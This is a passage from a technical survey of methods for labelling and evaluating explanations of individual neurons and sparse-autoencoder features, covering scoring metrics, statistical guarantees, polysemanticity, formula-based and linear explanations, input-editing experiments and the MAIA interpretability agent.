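Inflated scores could still rank explanations in the right order. For 49 sparse autoencoder features, Chen compared a commercial model's scores on ordinary text with its scores on Neuronpedia's trimmed passages. The average was about 0.15 higher on the trimmed passages, but the order of the features was similar (rank correlation 0.73). The two sets also differed in length and in their mix of active and inactive text, so the trimming may explain only part of the difference.

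Oversampling active inputs is harmless if one corrects for it. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) showed raters the inputs most likely to affect the correlation, then gave less weight to answers about inputs the sampling had favoured. An input 50 times as likely to be picked as under uniform sampling counted a fiftieth as much. This cut the number of inputs needed by a factor of about 30. A better way of combining noisy ratings cut the cost by another factor of five, and the estimated cost of checking 1,000 neuron-label pairs fell from $108,000 to $720.

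They used this method to compare the labels that five techniques gave to 100 neurons in each of two image networks, and the scores were low. The best technique, which chooses one concept to fit the whole range of a neuron's activations, averaged a correlation of 0.21 on one network and 0.24 on the other. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.18 and 0.19, ahead of two newer techniques built on large language models, whose labels describe only the strongest activations and are often too specific. Rater error explains some of the shortfall. Raters were wrong about 13% of the time, and for a rare concept even a small error rate produces more false positives than true ones. Even so, a typical one-concept label seems to account for little of a neuron's activity across a whole dataset.

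### How many inputs are enough?

Even a good metric gives only an estimate when it is computed on a sample, and Yan and colleagues ask how far that estimate can be from the true value. They treat labelling as machine learning in reverse, since it searches for a human concept that matches part of a network, whereas training searches for a network that matches human concepts. Statisticians have long studied how much a network's performance can differ between training data and new data, and Yan and colleagues adapt those results to labels.

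Write sim(f, c) for the true similarity between neuron f and concept c, over all inputs of the kind the researchers sampled, and ŝim(f, c) for the similarity measured on n inputs. The theorem has two assumptions. The list of candidate concepts C must be finite, and the inputs must be independent draws from one distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every concept in C satisfies

|ŝim(f, c) − sim(f, c)| ≤ r(δ/|C|)

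Here |C| is the number of candidates, and the error for a given concept exceeds r(δ) with probability at most δ. The formula divides δ by |C| because each extra candidate is another chance of a lucky match. If each of 1,000 concepts has at most a 0.005% chance of a large error, the chance that any of them has one is at most 5%. When none does, the true similarity of the chosen label is at most 2r below that of the best candidate, since the chosen label's similarity may be overestimated by up to r and the best candidate's underestimated by up to r.

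The size of r depends on the metric. For accuracy and AUROC it is

r(δ) = √[ ln(2/δ) / 2n ] for accuracy

r(δ) = √[ ln(2/δ) / 2ρ(1 − ρ)n ] for AUROC

where ρ is the share of inputs that contain the concept. Take 1,000 candidates, 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence. Then δ/|C| is 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, and ln(2/0.00005) is about 10.6. For accuracy, r is √(10.6/20,000), or about 0.023. For AUROC with a concept that occurs once in 1,000 inputs, ρ(1 − ρ) is 0.000999, and r is √(10.6/19.98), or about 0.73.

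AUROC runs from 0 to 1, and an unrelated concept scores 0.5, so a margin of 0.73 provides almost no guarantee. The margin is this wide because only about 10 of the 10,000 inputs contain the concept. Reducing it to 0.023 would take about 10 million inputs. Lengthening the list of candidates widens the margin much less. With 20,000 words instead of 1,000, the margin for accuracy rises only from 0.023 to 0.026.

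These are worst-case figures. Yan and colleagues found that, as the number of pictures grew, AUROC did much better on the last layer of a real image classifier than on synthetic data.

The small margin for accuracy is also of limited use, because a wrong label can have a high accuracy. If a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 pictures, the label "unicorn" has an accuracy of 0.999 even if none of the 10,000 shows a unicorn. The theorem guarantees that this number is close to the true accuracy, but not that the label is right. IoU is a better compromise. Its margin depends on the number of inputs where the neuron is active or the concept is present, and is about 0.10 with 500 such inputs.

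### A set of candidates instead of one label

Yan and colleagues also provide a way to check how easily a label could have been different. They use the bootstrap, which means drawing a new dataset of the same size from the original with replacement, so that some inputs appear several times and others not at all. They label the neuron again on each of 100 such datasets, then collect labels, starting with the most frequent, until the set covers at least 95 of the 100 runs. The neuron gets this set of candidates instead of a single label. The procedure adds only about 30% to the running time of CLIP-Dissect, because the network has to process each picture just once.

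On ResNet-50, the most frequent label came up in 79% of runs on average for Network Dissection and 67% for CLIP-Dissect. Network Dissection's most frequent label came up in 91% of runs on a vision transformer but 28% on ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, where it took seven labels on average to cover 90% of the runs.

A second theorem gives a minimum probability that the set contains the right concept. It assumes that the right concept is on the list and that its true similarity exceeds every other candidate's by some gap Δ. Let p be the chance that one run picks the wrong label. This chance shrinks as Δ or the dataset grows. If the set covers 95 of 100 runs, this minimum is the probability that at most four runs pick the wrong label, which is 99.7% when p is 1% and 44% when p is 5%.

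The assumption about the gap is hard to meet with a list of 20,000 English words because many of them are near-synonyms. The proof also treats the runs as independent trials, although all 100 reuse the same original inputs. If those inputs are unusual, every run can produce the same mistake. The bootstrap is probably more useful for detecting unstable labels than for proving that the right label is in the set.

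### Different inputs, different labels

Both theorems are about the kind of inputs the researchers sampled, and a neuron may appear to represent something quite different on another kind. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into 768 numbers. The paper examines which sentences most strongly activate neuron 221 in the model's last layer. Those from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels showed characters taking things out of pockets and bags. A researcher who used only one of these sources would have found a clear and convincing label.

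Many other neurons behaved the same way. Two annotators read groups of ten sentences without knowing whether each group contained a neuron's top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the groups from neurons and 14% of the random groups. Across four datasets, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

Random mixtures of neurons did just as well in the BERT study, with patterns in 82% of groups. In Network Dissection, however, random mixtures matched far fewer concepts than real neurons did. The two results may not conflict, because the BERT study used only ten sentences at a time and had no score to rule out vague patterns.

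Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. Each dataset covers a narrow slice of language, and BERT places the slices in separate regions, so the top sentences from two datasets have little in common. BERT also puts similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. And people are good at seeing patterns, though one annotator found them in 56% of cases and another in 92%. Oikarinen and colleagues add that looking only at top sentences measures recall, which cannot reveal that a label is too general.

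Some patterns did hold across datasets. For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four datasets as the neuron's activation rose, far more often than chance would produce. But between 23% and 30% of pairs showed such a trend in any single dataset, so most of these trends did not hold in all four. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing every interpretation on several datasets.

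Slight changes to the probing images can also change a neuron's label. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) added random noise with a standard deviation of 2% of the brightness range, too little for people to notice. In the last convolutional layer of an image network, this changed 29% of MILAN's free-text descriptions and 6% of Network Dissection's labels. The 29% figure depends on a cut-off for when two descriptions differ in meaning, which the researchers set by reading 500 pairs.

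Deliberate changes did far more damage. Altering less than 10% of the images, and no pixel by more than 4 steps out of 255, changed Network Dissection's label for 96% of the neurons tested in the last convolutional layer of one network and 99% in the last block of another. The edits could also produce a chosen label. Editing 2,532 of 63,296 images changed one neuron's label from "bus" to "bed". The neuron did respond to the edited pictures, so the labelling method worked correctly on bad data. But an auditor who accepts a probing dataset from the company under audit could get whatever labels the company wanted.

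Chance can strongly affect how well an explanation of a sparse autoencoder feature scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied one choice in the explanation pipeline at a time: the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model writing the explanations and the wording. In a small language model, the draw accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores. The type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%, although such scores are often used to compare types of autoencoder. Average scores hardly changed between draws, but the scores of individual features did. The ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as two random sets of ten would.

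Switching corpora also changed how the features ranked. Some of this change may reflect real differences between the corpora, since a feature that responds to program code will rarely activate on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues found the same instability between two collections of general web text, which suggests noise. Of the methods they tried, detection was the most stable, and rewording an explanation made little difference except in fuzzing.

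### What a perfect score would leave open

A label that passed all of these checks, with a correlation of 1 on a large sample and the same result on several datasets, would describe only when the neuron is active. Oikarinen and colleagues say that their framework covers only the path from input to activation, and they consider how the activation affects the output a separate but equally important question. The guarantees of Yan and colleagues have the same limit, because sim(f, c) does not involve the layers after the neuron.

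A high score does not even show that the network learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Such a model cannot predict text. In the larger models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, the features still got fuzzing scores close to those of features from the trained model. Scores fell to near chance only when every word got a new random code each time it appeared.

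The features from the random models were mostly simple, responding to one or a few particular tokens. A random network preserves enough information about its input to produce such features, and a feature that is active on the word "river" is easy to explain and confirm. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the fuzzing scores did not reflect this difference. The smallest models did show a gap in scores between trained and random weights, so the test can sometimes distinguish the two.

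More data of the same kind would not help either. In the toy example of wolves and huskies, a million more photographs from the same source would confirm the label "snow" for neuron A, and the theorem would correctly give a tiny margin of error. But the neuron would still not respond to snow pasted into a photograph, and it would still have no effect on the output.

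## What if a neuron responds to several concepts?

In the pets example, one label fitted the neuron perfectly and the only problem was finding it, but many neurons have no such label. A much-discussed example is a type of neuron in image classifiers that is active on both cats and cars. According to the introductory article *What are polysemantic neurons*, researchers who tested neurons of this kind found that only cats and cars activated them. If the neurons detected something cats and cars share, such as sleekness, snakes and ferrets should have activated them too.

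A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) lists more examples, which Dreyer and colleagues found in the image classifier ResNet-50. One neuron was active on lipstick and wild boars, and another on clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. (The clocks and locks at least have dials in common.)

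Suppose a neuron is active on all 110 cat pictures in a dataset, all 90 car pictures, and no others. The label "cat" has an IoU of 110/200 = 0.55 and "car" has 0.45, so the method returns "cat" and leaves out almost half of the pictures the neuron responds to. Precision doesn't reveal the omission, because "cat" has a precision of 1. A broader label such as "object" covers both cats and cars, but it also covers thousands of pictures on which the neuron is inactive.

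It is hard to say how common such neurons are. GPT-4's explanations scored low on most of GPT-2's neurons, which could mean that many are polysemantic, but some of those neurons may have a simple meaning that GPT-4 missed. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) took the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that responded most strongly to each of two classes of film review and found that the two sets overlapped by more than 60%. This is weak evidence of polysemanticity, because a neuron that responds only to talk about films would be in both sets.

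### More concepts than neurons

The usual explanation is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how this can work. They trained a tiny network to store five artificial concepts in two numbers and then recover them. When all five concepts were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues call storing extra concepts in this way superposition.

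Rare concepts are easier to pack together because they seldom occur at the same time. Two concepts that point in opposite directions cancel out if both are present. When only one is present, the reading along the opposite direction is negative, and the network's activation function turns it into zero. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a concept with strength 1 also produces a false reading of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for each neighbour. The network has to tolerate or filter out this interference. Spaces with many dimensions have much more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

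If concepts lie along such directions, most neurons will help represent several of them. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Neurons may also respond to several concepts for other reasons. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights produce polysemantic neurons even when there are more neurons than concepts. A larger network would therefore not necessarily give every concept its own neuron.

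### Formulas instead of single labels

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) keeps the masks and the IoU score of Network Dissection but allows the label to be a logical formula that joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For one neuron, "water" has an IoU of 0.14 and "river" has 0.08. "Water OR river" raises the score to 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" raises it to 0.16.

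With 1,105 concepts, there are about 12 billion ways to join three of them, so Mu and Andreas use a shortcut called beam search:

1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Join each of the ten to every concept in each allowed way, and score the results.
3. Keep the ten best new formulas and repeat step 2 until the formulas reach the maximum length.

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" applied formulas that combine concepts to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten, and increased little after that. Some labels changed a great deal. For example, Network Dissection labels one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula adds volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and other places to play, and excludes football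 fields, which raises the IoU to 0.17.

Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged 31% of them polysemantic. They did not count a neuron as polysemantic just because its formula combined unrelated words. For example, the pictures for "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all show vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label. Of the 88 neurons they judged meaningful, 28 had formulas that combined unrelated words but pictures that shared a visual feature.

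The method also works on text. In a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, Mu and Andreas found a neuron that fires mainly when the second sentence contains "nobody". The better a formula fitted a neuron in this network, the less accurate the network was when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60). In the image network, the correlation was positive (0.31). They attribute the difference to the concepts available for the formulas, which for text were mostly single words and parts of speech. A neuron that such concepts describe well probably implements a shortcut.

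### Do longer formulas fit noise?

Allowing longer formulas can't lower the best possible IoU, because the shorter ones are still available. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, found that three-concept formulas had a higher IoU than single concepts for over 99% of neurons in four networks. They proposed a different score, which takes the pictures that contain the labelled concept and measures the share in which the neuron is active on that concept. By this score, single concepts beat three-concept formulas for 54% to 56% of neurons in three of the networks and 38% in the fourth.

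This is inconclusive because the new score is a kind of precision and so favours labels that are too narrow. A more informative test would be to search for the formula on some of the pictures and score it on the rest.

Untrained networks provide clearer evidence of a problem. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) ran the search on such networks and still got formulas, typically unions of colours such as "black OR blue OR grey". They call these default labels. A trained neuron that gets a default label may not be detecting anything.

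Beam search can also miss the best formula, since it never returns to a combination it has discarded. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents an algorithm that calculates an upper limit on the score of every possible extension and skips those that cannot lead to the best formula. With Network Dissection's concepts, beam search missed the best three-concept formula for 9% of neurons in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. The best formulas raised IoU only slightly, for example from 0.073 to 0.077 on average for the affected ResNet neurons. Beam search's scores were therefore close to the best possible, but its labels are less trustworthy, because formulas with different meanings can score almost the same.

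Sometimes the formulas from beam search and the new algorithm score exactly the same. Beam search described one neuron as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron would not respond to ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no such images, so nothing supports this claim. The new algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which does not make that claim.

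### Different meanings at different strengths

Mu and Andreas's formulas describe only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. La Rosa and colleagues use a standard clustering algorithm to divide all non-zero activations into five ranges, then search for a three-concept formula for each range. They also found a way to estimate scores with less computation, which cut the search from over an hour per neuron to under two minutes and made five searches practical.

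Some neurons became more specific as activation rose, such as one that responded to streets in narrower and narrower contexts. Others responded to unrelated concepts in different activation ranges, such as one whose ranges covered windmills, closets and amusement parks. The researchers inspected 128 neurons across all five ranges and judged about 85% polysemantic, although they warn that this judgment is subjective. The figure is also higher partly because five formulas give more chances for an unrelated concept to appear.

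The lowest range had the highest average IoU, 0.27 compared with 0.09 for the highest range, but 93% of its formulas were default labels. Large areas overlap by chance, and two unrelated areas that each cover 40% of all pixels have an expected IoU of about 0.25. A high score in a low range is therefore weak evidence that the formula describes what the neuron responds to.

### How much do the strongest activations matter?

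If weak activations hardly affected the network's output, it would be reasonable to ignore them. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this on ResNet-50 with 50,000 ImageNet pictures. They set one neuron at a time to zero and measured, for each picture, how the network's accuracy and its loss changed. (Loss is the error measure that training reduces.) The average of the two changes, each as a share of the network's total, is the neuron's impact on that picture. They then ranked the pictures by how strongly they activate the neuron and calculated

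share of effect = Σ |impact| over the top pictures / Σ |impact| over all pictures

The averages over all the neurons were:

| Pictures included, from the strongest activation down | Share of the neuron's effect |
| --- | --- |
| Top 0.03% (15 pictures, as in MILAN) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 pictures, as in CLIP-Dissect) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

A picture in the top 0.2% has about 7.6 times the effect of an average one, but there are so few of these pictures that they account for very little of the total effect. In later layers, the effect is more concentrated in the top pictures. The top 10% account for 39% of the effect in the last block of layers, compared with 12% in the first layer.

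These figures show that the effect is spread over many pictures, but they don't show that weak activations improve the predictions. The formula adds absolute values, so a picture on which the neuron slightly harms the prediction counts as much as one on which it slightly helps. Still, an explanation based on 15 or 100 pictures leaves out nearly all the pictures on which removing the neuron changes the prediction.

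### A neuron as a weighted sum

Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe the whole range of activations at once, as a sum of concepts with weights:

predicted activation = w₁ · P(c₁ | x) + w₂ · P(c₂ | x) + …

P(c | x) is the probability that picture x contains concept c. It comes from human labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, adjusted so that its probabilities matched known labels. The explanation of one neuron begins "2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled". Unlike an OR formula, which can only mark a picture as a match or not, this weighted sum can predict that snowmobiles activate the neuron more than sleds do.

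They fit the weights on 70% of the pictures in two stages. In the first, they give every candidate concept a weight and minimise

Σ (predicted activation − real activation)² + λ Σ |w|

The second term penalises large weights and pushes most weights to zero. (They also add a very small penalty on squared weights.) This still leaves too many concepts to read, so in the second stage they build a short list. At each step they try the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights, add the one that improves the prediction most, and fit the weights again without the penalty. They stop at ten concepts, or earlier if another concept would improve the prediction too little. This takes about four seconds per neuron.

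The snowmobile neuron activates most strongly on snow and skiing. It also activates more weakly on dogs and similar animals, and the older methods miss these weaker responses.

To compare methods, Oikarinen and Weng had a different SigLIP model predict activations from each explanation on the 20% of pictures they had kept aside for testing. They also ran the causal test of Bills and colleagues, putting the predicted activations in place of the real ones, and measured the change in loss. On this second test, a perfect prediction scores 1 and always predicting the neuron's average scores 0. The results for the last block of ResNet-50 were:

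| Method | Correlation with real activations | Score when predictions replace activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.022 |
| Linear, human labels | 0.292 | 0.043 |
| Linear, SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.073 |

The improvement can't come from fitting noise in the pictures used to choose the weights, because the test pictures were new. Some of it may come just from using several concepts where the older methods give one description. The SigLIP version could also have gained from sharing a model family with the judge, but it kept its lead when the judge came from another family. The absolute scores are still low. A correlation of 0.377 accounts for about 14% of the variation in activation, and the best explanations remove only about 7% of the disturbance caused by replacing the neuron's activation with its average.

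### Splitting an explanation into meanings

*NeuronScope* addresses the same problem in language models. It collects the texts that activate a neuron most and has GPT-4o write broad explanations that include every plausible pattern. GPT-4o then splits these into single conditions, such as "this neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar wording, and each group counts as one meaning. For each meaning, GPT-4o uses the earlier explanations and their scores to write eight new candidates per round, for up to five rounds. The score is the simulation correlation that Bills and colleagues used.

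The paper tests 200 frequently active neurons per layer in four layers each of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. It finds an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama and 2.2 to 2.5 in the other two. Rewriting raised the correlation by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama and from 0.517 to 0.619 in layer 18 of Gemma.

*NeuronScope* measures its gain against the same pipeline without rewriting, so the gain shows the benefit of rewriting, not of splitting. Some of the gain may also come from selection, because the pipeline keeps the best-scoring of up to 40 candidates. The paper compares its method with an outside one only by showing descriptions side by side. In one of these examples, it gives a Llama neuron three meanings: the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for a notable institution, and the names of towns anywhere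 in the world. These are one idea at three levels of generality, so the neuron may have fewer meanings than the method reports. The method groups sentences that GPT-4o wrote, so the number of meanings depends partly on how GPT-4o phrased them. It also starts from the strongest activations, which in ResNet-50 carried little of a neuron's effect.

### Is the neuron the wrong unit?

All these methods make the description longer to fit the neuron. If superposition is the cause, it may make more sense to look for a different unit with a shorter description. A concept would then be a direction, or particular mixture of neurons, and a single neuron would show fragments of many concepts. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites a study of the Pythia language models by Gurnee and colleagues, who found many polysemantic neurons but could recover concepts cleanly from small groups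 of them. Bills and colleagues found mixtures of neurons in GPT-2 that GPT-4 could explain far better than single neurons, which supports the same view. Mu and Andreas also concede that explaining neurons one at a time cannot detect a concept spread over several.

Still, neurons are actual components of the network. In many layers the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes concepts somewhat more likely to line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that other parts of a network have no such function, including the lists of numbers that carry information between a language model's layers. In those parts, there is no reason to expect a single number to be more meaningful than a mixture of them. This may help explain why random mixtures did as well as neurons in BERT's final output but much worse in the image networks of Network Dissection.

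Sparse autoencoders are the most popular way to look for better units than single neurons, but they add another source of error. Their features are part of the autoencoder, so researchers still have to show that the original network relies on what those features represent. High feature scores are not enough to show this, since features from networks with random weights can also get them. The assumption that a concept is a single direction may also be too simple. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable concepts have a more complicated geometry, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) also questions the assumption. Features or groups of neurons seem better for finding where a language model represents a concept, but learning what happens when a particular neuron changes still requires studying that neuron.

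Changing the unit doesn't remove the choice between similarity-based and causal methods, because both apply to any direction. Write a for the list of activations in a layer and d for a direction of length 1. The direction's activation is the dot product a · d, and researchers can compare it with a concept just as they compare f(x). To set it to a chosen value v, they replace a with

a + (v − a · d) d

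A single neuron is the special case in which the direction d has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) intervenes on both features and neurons, and examines how changing one feature affects the model's handling of unrelated features that interfere with it. We should expect such side effects in superposition, where moving along one direction also changes the readings along every direction not perpendicular to it.

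## What does changing the input show about a neuron?

Suppose a neuron in an image network is active on photographs of planes in the sky. The neuron may respond to planes, to sky, or only to planes with sky around them. La Rosa and colleagues use this case to show how hard it is to separate causes from correlations by looking at photographs. Outlining the plane is of limited help, because an activation deep in the network depends on a wide area of the picture, so the neuron can be active at the plane's position and still depend on the sky around it.

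Editing the photograph can show whether the neuron responds to the plane or the sky. We can replace the sky with the inside of a hangar, leave the plane untouched and run the picture through the network again. We can also erase the plane from both versions.

| What the neuron responds to | Plane in sky | Plane in hangar | Empty sky | Empty hangar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
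| Sky | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Planes or sky | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Planes with sky around them | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four neurons look the same on the original photograph, but each has its own pattern across the edits. The empty hangar is there to check that the new background doesn't activate the neuron by itself. In general, the effect of a concept on a neuron is

effect = f(x with the concept) − f(x without it)

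where the two versions of x are otherwise the same. Researchers usually average this over many inputs.

La Rosa and colleagues include an automatic test of this kind among their scores. They hide everything in a picture except the area that fits the label, then use cosine similarity to compare the neuron's activations before and after. A high score means the pattern of activation stays similar without the background. Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the activations, though, so a neuron whose activations all fell by half would still get a perfect score.

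### Removing words and repeating phrases

Text is easier to edit than pictures, since one can simply delete a word. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017), in *Representation of Linguistic Form and Function in Recurrent Neural Networks*, did this with a network that reads a caption and predicts features of the picture it describes. The network reads one word at a time and updates a list of activations as it goes. The list at the end of the sentence, h_end, represents the whole sentence. The importance of word i in sentence S is then

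omission(i, S) = 1 − cosine(h_end(S), h_end(S without word i))

The score for "black" in "the black dog is running" comes from comparing that sentence with "the dog is running". In "a baby sits on a bed laughing with a laptop computer open", "baby" and "bed" had the highest scores. The picture that best matched the full caption showed a baby on a bed with a laptop. With "baby" deleted, the best match showed a man lying on a bed.

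This score compares the activations of a whole layer, although Lee and colleagues' survey presents it as a measure of a single neuron. Kádár and colleagues studied single neurons with a similarity-based method, measuring how strongly each neuron's activations were associated with particular words and grammatical patterns. One neuron, for example, had high activations on "man preparing" and "gets ready".

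Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) tried word removal on single neurons in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*. They worked with convolutional networks that classify or translate text. For each neuron they took the sentences that activated it most, replaced a phrase c with meaningless characters and added up the falls in activation:

removal score = (1/Z) Σ [a(s) − a(s with c masked)]

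Here a(s) is the neuron's average activation across sentence s, the sum covers the top sentences that contain c, and Z is a scaling factor. They dropped this score because it favours long phrases. Masking "hit the ball" also masks "hit", so the longer phrase tends to score higher even if only "hit" affects the neuron's activation.

Their final method repeats the phrase instead. They split each neuron's top ten sentences into phrases, words and parts of words, so that "John hit the balls" yields "hit the balls", "the balls", "balls", "ball" and "s", among others. They then repeat each candidate until it is as long as an average training sentence, as in "the ball the ball the ball", and measure

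repetition score = a(c c c … c)

The three candidates with the highest scores become the neuron's labels. Without the fixed length, long phrases would again have an advantage, because activation tends to rise with the amount of text. One neuron in a translation network got the labels "what", "who" and "where", and another got "sure", "know" and "aware". A neuron in a classifier got the years 1999, 1969 and 1992.

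As a check, Na and colleagues showed that training sentences containing a neuron's labels activate it more than random sentences do. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the labels come from the sentences that activate the neuron most. If a phrase occurs only once in the training data, the only sentence containing it is one of those top sentences.

Removing a token tests whether it is necessary for activation, while repeating it tests whether it is sufficient. For example, EleutherAI's feature for "stop" activates when the word follows "don't" or "won't". Deleting "don't" from "please don't stop" would deactivate the feature, so "don't" is necessary there, but repeating "stop" would not activate it, so "stop" isn't sufficient.

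Repeating a phrase produces odd sentences, and Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2022) warn in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* that the method may pick out neurons that respond to repetition itself. Repeating unrelated phrases as well would expose such neurons. Researchers can also construct the text from scratch. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) adjusted short phrases step by step to raise a neuron's activation, and reached higher activations than a simple search through existing text. According to Sajjad and colleagues, text made this way is often nonsense, which makes it hard to tell what the neuron responds to.

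### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one property. Suppose a neuron in a language model seems to represent "plural subject". In most sentences the subject is also the nearest noun before the verb, so ordinary text will rarely separate the two. Four sentence openings can do so:

| Opening | Plural subject | Plural nearest noun | Any plural noun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
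| The key to the cabinet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The keys to the cabinet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The key to the cabinets | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The keys to the cabinets | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even these pairs differ in more than number, because every plural here ends in "s". A neuron that detects words ending in "s" would match the last column. Adding "child" and "children" would tell the two apart. It is probably impossible to build a pair that differs in exactly one respect, so it is better to use several kinds of pair whose side effects differ. (Mediation analysis, a neuron intervention, starts from the same swap of singular and plural.)

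### An agent that runs the experiments

Somebody has to guess which property to change. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) leave the guessing to MAIA, a system built on GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts pictures. MAIA writes short programs that run experiments on a neuron, looks at the results and writes the next program. It can

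- fetch the 15 pictures from an ImageNet collection that activate the neuron most;
- generate new pictures from a written prompt;
- edit a picture according to a written instruction;
- have a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which knows nothing of the earlier experiments, describe what a set of pictures has in common.

MAIA often starts with the real pictures, forms a hypothesis and tests it. For example, if the top pictures show bowties, it can generate one picture of a bowtie on a pet and another of a bowtie on a child. It can also add antelope horns to a horse, a combination that no ordinary dataset would contain. When it is confident, it writes a description and a short label.

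Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA on 100 neurons in each of three image networks and compared its labels with MILAN's and, for a quarter of the neurons, with those of human experts who had the same tools. To score a neuron's labels, a language model wrote seven prompts per label for pictures that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated pictures. A second language model then chose, from the pooled 42 prompts, the seven that fitted each label best and the seven that fitted it worst, and an image generator drew them. If a label is good, the neuron should respond much more strongly to the first group of images than to the second. MAIA's labels scored higher than MILAN's on all three networks and often about as well as the experts'.

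Nobody knows the right labels for real neurons, so the MAIA evaluation also used 85 artificial ones built from an object detector. Some respond to one concept, some to either of two, and some to a concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges saw the true label and two descriptions and picked the better match. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's in 73% of trials and to the experts' in 53%. The artificial neurons are limited to simple concepts that the detector can find, so they are probably easier to describe than many real ones.

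MAIA costs much more than a method that labels a fixed set of pictures. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), rerunning it with the cheaper GPT-4o cost about $65 for 100 neurons in a ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 in a vision transformer. Both figures include second attempts for neurons that got no description in the first run, about 10 in the ResNet-50 and about 20 in the vision transformer.

Later agents keep the same basic design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) presents SAIA, which can run on newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and can reuse results from one experiment in the next. In 2024, Rott Shaham and colleagues found that freely available models did this work far worse than GPT-4V. *AnyBottle* (2026) includes a shortened MAIA prompt for models that researchers can run on their own computers. The agent is instructed to prefer one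 to three prompts or edits per experiment and has to conclude after 25 rounds.

*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies a similar idea to neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. It uses a "digital twin", a network that models how the real neurons respond. The pipeline describes the pictures that excite a neuron most and those that suppress it most, then generates new pictures from both descriptions and checks the twin's response. Including both extremes seems useful, since the real pictures MAIA uses are only those that excite a neuron most. But because the new pictures are tested on the twin, the results apply to the monkey's neurons only as far as the twin is accurate.

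### When edited and generated inputs mislead

Editing tools often change the wrong thing. The one MAIA uses sometimes fails to remove an object, removes a different one, or alters far too much of the picture. Its image generator is also unreliable when asked to leave something out, as in a flagpole without a flag. Rott Shaham and colleagues therefore instruct MAIA to write "replace the bowtie with a plain shirt" instead of "remove the bowtie". This edit is more likely to work, but it also adds a shirt, which the neuron may respond to.

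A control edit helps. In the plane example, we could repaint an equally large area that has nothing to do with the sky, and count only the difference between the two edits:

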